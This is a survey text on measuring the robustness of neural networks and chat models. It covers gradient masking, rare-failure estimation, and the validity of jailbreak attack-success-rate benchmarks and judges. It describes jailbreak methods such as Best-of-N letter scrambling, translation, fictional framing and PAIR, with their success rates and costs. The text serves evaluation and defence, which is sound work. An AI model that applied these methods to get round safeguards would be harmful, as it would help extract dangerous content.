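Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking can inflate the CLEVER score. If a network first rounds every colour value to one of 256 levels, the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER then finds no slope and gives the network the highest possible score, even though the rounding has hardly changed how the network behaves.

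The proof behind CLEVER does not cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow modifies this example by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp, which the proof does cover. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points will almost never land on one. Rounding errors inside a computer can also have this effect by accident, and CLEVER does not detect it. Goodfellow's broader criticism is that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and an estimate does not guarantee robustness as a bound would.

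Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for developers, who know what their network does to an image. A developer can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. When Weng and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet classifier with 100 images, masking no longer raised the score. With random target labels, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 when the network first reduced the number of colour levels, and 0.278 when it first applied JPEG compression.

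This answers the objection about masking only if the evaluator has noticed the masking, and it does not turn the estimate into a bound. The errors on Inception-v3 occurred without any deliberate masking. CLEVER is more useful as a check on an attack. If an attack needs a change far larger than the score, Weng and colleagues recommend looking for a better attack.

### The probability of failure under random changes

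*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely a random change to an input is to make a network fail. The evaluator decides how inputs vary, for example by letting every colour value shift by a random amount within the budget. The failure probability is the share of these variants on which the network fails. It distinguishes a network that fails on one variant in ten from one that fails on one in a billion, whereas a verifier's counterexample shows only that a network can fail.

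Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend a similar measure, arguing that most real inputs do not come from an adversary. They consider worst-case robustness too strict for practical networks and require only that a network be robust with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

Plain sampling is too slow if failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues use *multi-level splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

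1. Draw 10,000 random variants of the input and measure the correct label's lead on each.
2. Keep the 1,000 variants with the smallest leads. The largest lead among them becomes the threshold.
3. Copy these variants until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy at random many times, but reject any move that takes its lead back above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower and lower thresholds until at least a tenth of the variants fail.

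Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40% of the variants fail after eight rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion. Plain sampling would need 250 million variants on average to find one failure, and about 25 billion to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already checked 500 questions about this network and found that failure was possible in 172 of them. Splitting found a failure in all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per case and missed 8 of the 172, even with ten billion samples. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

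The method can also reveal side effects of robust training. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier while it learned to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Why a tiny failure probability does not stop an attacker

An attacker chooses changes deliberately rather than at random. In the linear model from the panda example, an attacker could move the sum by more than 1,000 times the average weight, while random noise mostly cancelled out. Suppose all weights are equal in size and the correct label leads by 100 times that size. Random shifts of 0.007 then have less than a 1 in 10²⁹⁴ chance of overcoming the lead, but an attacker can overcome it with less than a tenth of the budget.

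Splitting would report a failure probability of zero for this model. The method needs a lower limit on the probability, because it would otherwise run forever on a network that cannot fail. Webb and colleagues set this limit at about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. They acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, since the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are. A failure probability is suitable for accidents, such as those caused by sensor noise or bad weather, but for attacks it measures at best how well a model withstands an attacker who guesses blindly.

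### What zero failures can prove

The 3/n bound for random audits that find no attacks also applies to tests in which none of n random trials fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n random trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So 3,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with up to 1,000 failures per million requests. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, which for 3,000 trials is roughly 1,600 failures per million requests.

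The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. If a judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Harmful answers that are too rare to show up in a test can still matter once a model is deployed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

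### Success over repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 1%, this gives 63% for 100 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula to show that 90 tries at 1% each give a success rate of about 60%, although no single try is more effective. It adds that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt or sets of requests that differ in difficulty.

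Differences in difficulty can change the result considerably. The three invented prompt sets below all have an attempt-level attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half the prompts, 0% on the others | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
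| 100% on one prompt in 100, 0% on the others | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore overestimates the risk whenever success rates differ between prompts. An evaluator needs to know how the rates vary, and especially how many are close to zero.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. Their attack takes a harmful request, scrambles some of its letters, changes capitals at random and swaps in a few wrong characters. It sends new variants until the model complies or the attacker reaches N tries. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and people checked every answer that the automated judge had flagged.

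With 10,000 tries per request, the ASR was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without any changes to the request, had succeeded for 0.6% of requests. The attack was also cheap, as 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 in total and gave an ASR of 50%. Newer models have long since replaced both of these, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The way the ASR grew with the number of tries has had more lasting influence. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law:

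−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. A curve through these two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, using natural logarithms. It gives 62% for 1,000 tries and predicts 88% for 100,000.

Hughes and colleagues tested such predictions by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and extrapolating to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, which is more dangerous for a defender than forecasts that are too high.

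*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where the power law comes from. On any single prompt, the chance that all tries fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. But a typical set contains many prompts with very small success rates, and attacks succeed on more of them as the number of tries grows. Averaged over the set, the exponential curves form a power law. The ASR curve approaches 100% only under the assumption that no prompt has a success rate of exactly zero. If half of the prompts were unbreakable, as in the second row of the table, the ASR would level off at 50%.

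A prompt that succeeds once may fail when it is sent again. When Hughes and colleagues resent their successful prompts, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if every one of k tries succeeds. A prompt that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.03% chance of succeeding all five times. The 67% figure is the right one for an attacker who needs a harmful answer only once, while the 0.03% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to share a prompt that works for everyone.

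### Predicting the ASR from 100 tries

Running thousands of tries on every prompt is expensive, so an owner may want to predict the result from far fewer. The obvious method is to estimate each prompt's success rate from 100 tries, put it into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and average the results. However, this assigns a success rate of zero to every prompt on which all 100 tries failed. By the 3/n rule, such a prompt may have a success rate of up to 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

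Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this mistake by estimating how success rates are distributed over the whole set of prompts. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each prompt. One of its two parameters, α, describes how common very small success rates are. The ASR after N tries then follows from the ASR after n tries:

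ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of prompts fall within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 tries. With an α of 0.2, which means more prompts with tiny success rates, it predicts only 75%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The method was tested on the HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000. Over the 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was about 6 points, for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where the predicted ASR was 82.5% and the true ASR was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so an owner should expect them to overstate the model's robustness slightly.

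The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in the prompt was less effective on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but overtook it at 15 tries. An owner who allows 1,000 tries but tested each prompt only once would have mistaken ADV-LLM for the greater threat.

The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs. For random letter changes on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that 466 tries would be enough to break 95% of requests, and the true number was 484. A model's owner could use such an estimate to decide how many attempts to allow per account, but it applies only to attackers who use the tested attack.

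*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a Beta distribution and criticises fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. It recommends using more of the available tries on the hardest prompts, because these determine how the curve continues and a few tries reveal very little about them.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that the ASR follows a power law. Biroli attacked five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. In Biroli's theory, the exponent of the power law rises slowly as N increases, so a curve with a fixed exponent underestimates the ASR at large N. This would be consistent with the low forecasts of Hughes and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues. A statistical model with five parameters, fitted to at most 100 variants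 per prompt, predicted the results for up to 10,000 variants.

All these predictions assume independent tries, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. The predictions may therefore underestimate an attacker who learns from refusals.

### Forecasting rare failures across many queries

A deployed model receives many different queries, most of them only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst of them will be. They call the chance that a query produces a certain harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

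1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The largest probabilities often account for most of this risk, and a small test is unlikely to include the queries that have them. The forecast therefore extends the upper tail of the test results in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
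4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A model that looked safe in the test would have a realistic chance of failing on the worst of those 100,000 queries.

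The line is an assumption about the tail that extreme-value theory supports for many distributions, but a test set may be too small to show the tail's true shape. Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The first test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computing time, it mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries estimated this probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts based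 on the bell curve were wrong by a factor of about 250 on average.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated that probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve, so its errors were more often on the cautious side. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000, and those forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

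A smaller and more realistic test used full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed one half.

These errors are large compared with those in the ASR forecasts, but the task is also harder. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a failure expected once a month from one expected once a century. The tests covered at most a few hundred thousand queries, while a large service may receive billions. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

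### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need elicitation probabilities that may be far below one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues measured how often such small probabilities occur by asking five open-weight models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. For each question, they first took the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of questions with at least one answer that an automated judge rated as harmful.

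| Model | Single answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of questions would appear in the last column even if no answer were harmful. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. These mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge is much less reliable on Llama's answers.

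Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues replace it with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

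Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original model gives it once in 100,000 times. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer will appear about 50 times, and each appearance has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. The answer would probably not have appeared at all in 500 samples from the original model.

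The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. These estimates may be too low if the original model can be harmful in ways that the unsafe version rarely is. The method also requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an interface cannot use it.

A precise estimate for one wording of a question may be of little use for a different wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to create a jailbreak. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording most likely to produce one. An attacker who tries a few phrasings may therefore succeed far sooner than one who repeats the same question thousands of times.

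Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare failures without access to the weights in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use the same splitting idea as Webb and colleagues, but vary the whole prompt instead of an image. A separate open-weight model turns random numbers into prompts, and the method moves step by step towards prompts that make the tested model behave worse. They applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models to find prompts that trigger extremely long answers, which waste computing time. They needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate.

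The estimated probabilities varied considerably with the model that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a failure will occur in use. An owner can use them to choose between two models tested with the same prompt generator, but cannot multiply them by the number of monthly requests to get the expected number of failures.

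## Attack success rates of chat models

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these attack success rates (ASRs) do not show which method is better, because Huang and colleagues gave Generation Exploitation 392 chances per prompt and GCG only one.

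### The best of 392 responses against one

Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, without changing the prompt. Huang and colleagues generated eight responses with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per prompt. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the prompt as broken if a separate judge rated that response a success. For GCG, they generated one response per prompt with one setting.

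The extra chances can explain a very large difference. By the repeated-tries formula, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. GCG goes through 500 versions of its added text during its search, so a fairer test could try 392 of them and count a prompt as broken if any worked. Readers can rarely recalculate a published rate this way, because few studies release the results of individual attempts.

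Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses for every prompt and setting. When they counted single responses, the ASR stayed at about 20% for almost all settings. When they counted prompts with at least one success in 49 tries, it rose steeply with temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed on a single try, but it gave a small chance of success to others that had practically none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

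Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per prompt for each method but only one for the unmodified prompts. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%.

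However, the 83% is probably too high. It comes from Huang and colleagues' judge, which Chu and colleagues did not use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied the same judge to 100 responses per request from the same model, again without a jailbreak, and got an ASR of 80% on 50 requests. A different judge gave 50%, and an informal manual check gave about 42%. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Such text is even more likely at a temperature of 2.0 than at the 0.8 used in that test. Anyone who allows an attack 50 tries should still give the unmodified prompt 50 tries and score both with the same judge.

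### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability. The threat model defines this probability by stating which harmful requests the attacker might make, under what conditions, and what counts as success. Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety only if they meet two conditions:

- *Conceptual coherence*: the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing.
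- *Measurement validity*: each ASR accurately measures its own probability.

The comparison of 89% with 31% lacks conceptual coherence, even with a perfect judge, because the two figures estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Testing more prompts would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two comparable.

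Comparisons between types of harm are often confounded by differences in the prompts. If a model fails on 60% of prompts about adult content and 20% of prompts about hate speech, the adult-content prompts may simply be easier to get answered. The comparison makes sense if both sets are representative samples of what users ask, because the rates then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

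### Test prompts that are not harmful

An ASR is also less valid if the test includes prompts that a model can safely answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models answered 31% to 52% of them overall and 80% to 94% in some categories. One prompt in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any policy would forbid.

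Chu and colleagues also reported an ASR of more than 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in this category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly have violated that policy, answering seven arguably would have, and answering two clearly would not have. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something. When one of them asked for help producing campaign posts, Llama 3 asked for more details and wrote no posts.

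Even a modest share of harmless prompts can account for most of the reported attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 30 of 100 test prompts are harmless and the model answers all of them, while an attack succeeds on 7 of the 70 harmful ones. If the harmless answers count as successes, the reported ASR is 37%, but the rate on harmful prompts is 10%.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) started with about 12,000 prompts and kept only those for which at least two of 12 models gave a response that an automated evaluator rated unsafe. The developers ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely, and two reviewers then chose 24 in each of 11 categories. The benchmark leaves out specialised advice, such as legal or medical questions, because the only violation there is a missing disclaimer.

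### How judge errors change the ASR

Studies also define success differently. As the developers of the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* point out, it can mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its response served the harmful purpose. Once an evaluator has chosen a definition, the judge's errors have a predictable effect on the ASR:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

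Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The measured attack success rates (ASRs) still differ by 14 points. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and ASRs.

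| System | True rate α | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Out of 100 responses from system B, the judge correctly counts 45 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 15 of the 50 failures as successes, for a total of 60. For system A, it counts 38 successes correctly and 8 failures wrongly, for a total of 46. B looks more vulnerable only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on its responses.

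Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their tests, the choice of judge changed which model seemed safer. The ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

A judge with the same error rates on every model still distorts the measured attack success rates. With the error rates for system B, it overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. It also shrinks the difference between two models' rates to 60% of its true size, because it multiplies that difference by TPR − FPR.

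### Correcting for known judge errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) = 50%, and for system B (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction, which comes from medical testing, to language-model judges. They estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of responses labelled by people, and calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both the test and the labelled sample.

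That uncertainty can be large. In one of their examples, the judge has system B's error rates and flags 30% of responses, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually easy because the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. If the same judge flagged half the responses, Lee and colleagues' formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels, however many responses the judge had scored.

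Ignoring part of this uncertainty makes a result look too precise. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper about a jailbreak method, checked its judge on 279 human-labeled responses. The judge caught 104 of 122 violations and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses, so its TPR was 85% and its FPR 10%. The paper concludes that the attack's true ASR lies between 68% and 73%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone would give an interval about 12 points wide at that ASR, more than twice the published width.

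*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is so weak that its TPR is close to its FPR, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Using the judge's error rates on one model to correct another model's ASR also assumes that they are the same on both. An evaluator who applied the judge's error rates on system B to system A would estimate a true rate of 27% instead of 50%.

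### Judges compared with human labels

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges on two collections of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu ran all five on the same one so that differences would come from the judging method. The table shows three of the judges on the harder collection, which has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had rated 73 of these as successful jailbreaks, a true ASR of 22.1%. The figures are derived from Mu's published percentages.

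| Judge | Successes caught | Failures wrongly counted | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 | 25.8% |

JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, while JailbreakBench gives a single overall verdict. JADES was also the most accurate on the other collection, judging 92.3% of 400 responses correctly. Its developers compiled that collection, so its lead on the 330 responses, which came from the developers of a rival judge, is better evidence.

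JailbreakBench's judge misclassified 48 responses, but the benchmark's ASR is less than four percentage points too high because the successes the judge missed offset more than half of its false positives. An accurate ASR is therefore weak evidence of an accurate judge. On a more robust model, fewer missed successes would offset the false positives, so the ASR would be less accurate. If no attack succeeded, the same judge would still produce an ASR of about 12%.

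*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower judge accuracy. It uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four common judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge was 88.3% accurate on Mu's 400 responses, but only 45% accurate on its worst combination of model and attack.

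The choice of responses explains at least part of this contrast. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and contained many harmless responses that one judge had already wrongly flagged. The results are weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on all responses, but they show how unreliable a flag can be.

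False flags accumulate over repeated tries, so they inflate the ASR most for attacks that rely on many tries. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the authors multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. This adjustment removes false successes but does not add missed ones, so the adjusted rates may be too low.

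Asking several judges is not a reliable remedy. For some requests, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Changing the judge or the number of attempts

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. It scored the results in three ways: with keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success; with Huang and colleagues' classifier; and with a Qwen3 model following StrongReject's instructions. The table gives average ASRs over the three models.

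| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. On one model, the researchers read the responses that the classifier had scored and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier counted no successes for DeepInception and the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. The researchers had not checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so its figures may also be wrong.

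They then changed the number of attempts for two attacks on the model Vicuna and kept the Qwen3 judge. With one response per request, DeepInception had an ASR of 32%. With up to 25 responses, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Fewer responses may not explain the whole fall, because the rewriting attack also had to start from one version of the request instead of five. With only 50 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points, but DeepInception's change from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead is too large to be due to chance alone.

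### One configuration or all of them

Most attacks have settings, such as the template or the number of rounds, and studies often report only the best configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how many more prompts an attack succeeds on when the attacker tries every configuration. *Union coverage* is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeds. They tested two attacks on 100 prompts. In PAIR, a second language model refines the prompt, while bijection learning encodes the request.

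| Attack and model | Configurations | Average ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

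The ASR of the best configuration is a poor guide to that of the others. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best configuration had an ASR of 81%, about five times the average of 15.9%. Maple and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the best and average ASR as a share of the best, which here gives (81 − 15.9)/81 = 0.80. A value near zero would mean that all configurations work about equally well.

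The names of these measures also cause confusion. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1 ASR" for the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds, while the paper introducing GPTFuzzer, another attack, uses it for the ASR of the single best variant. PAIR's "Top-1 ASR" on Mistral-7B would be 88% under the first definition and 69% under the second.

Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations break different prompts. Their data do not establish this, because union coverage also rises with extra tries, and they did not compare it with the best configuration given the same number of tries. After one round on Mistral-7B, PAIR's three templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24%. If their successes had been independent, the three together would have broken 49% of prompts; they broke 48%. Judge errors may also add to union coverage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged 97 of 3,600 responses,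 so a false positive rate of 1% would account for about 35 of them.

If attackers can try many configurations, union coverage is more relevant to a model's owner than the best single ASR. The reverse is true if a limit on attempts forces attackers to choose one configuration.

### What an ASR must state

A reader can interpret an ASR only if the report gives five pieces of information:

| Item | What to state |
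|---|---|
| Goals | The harmful requests, how the evaluator chose them, and why answering them would be harmful |
| Attempts | The number of responses per request, when the attack stops, and whether one success is enough |
| Settings | The model version, temperature and system instructions, and every attack configuration tried |
| Judge | The definition of success, and the judge's error rates for each model and attack |
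| Confidence interval | The uncertainty from both the choice of requests and the judge's errors |

Reports should give an attack's success rate (ASR) alongside the ASR of the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts, because the comparison shows how much the attack itself contributes.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report tests of four leading models from July 2026. They count jailbreaks instead of requests, and call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Among 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 500 jailbreaks assembled with expert guidance, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against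 the other two models.

Timm and colleagues also report confidence intervals, the judge's error rates by model and area, and the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 means that fewer than about 0.3% of jailbreaks assembled this way would be universal. This bound does not apply to attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which the test left out.

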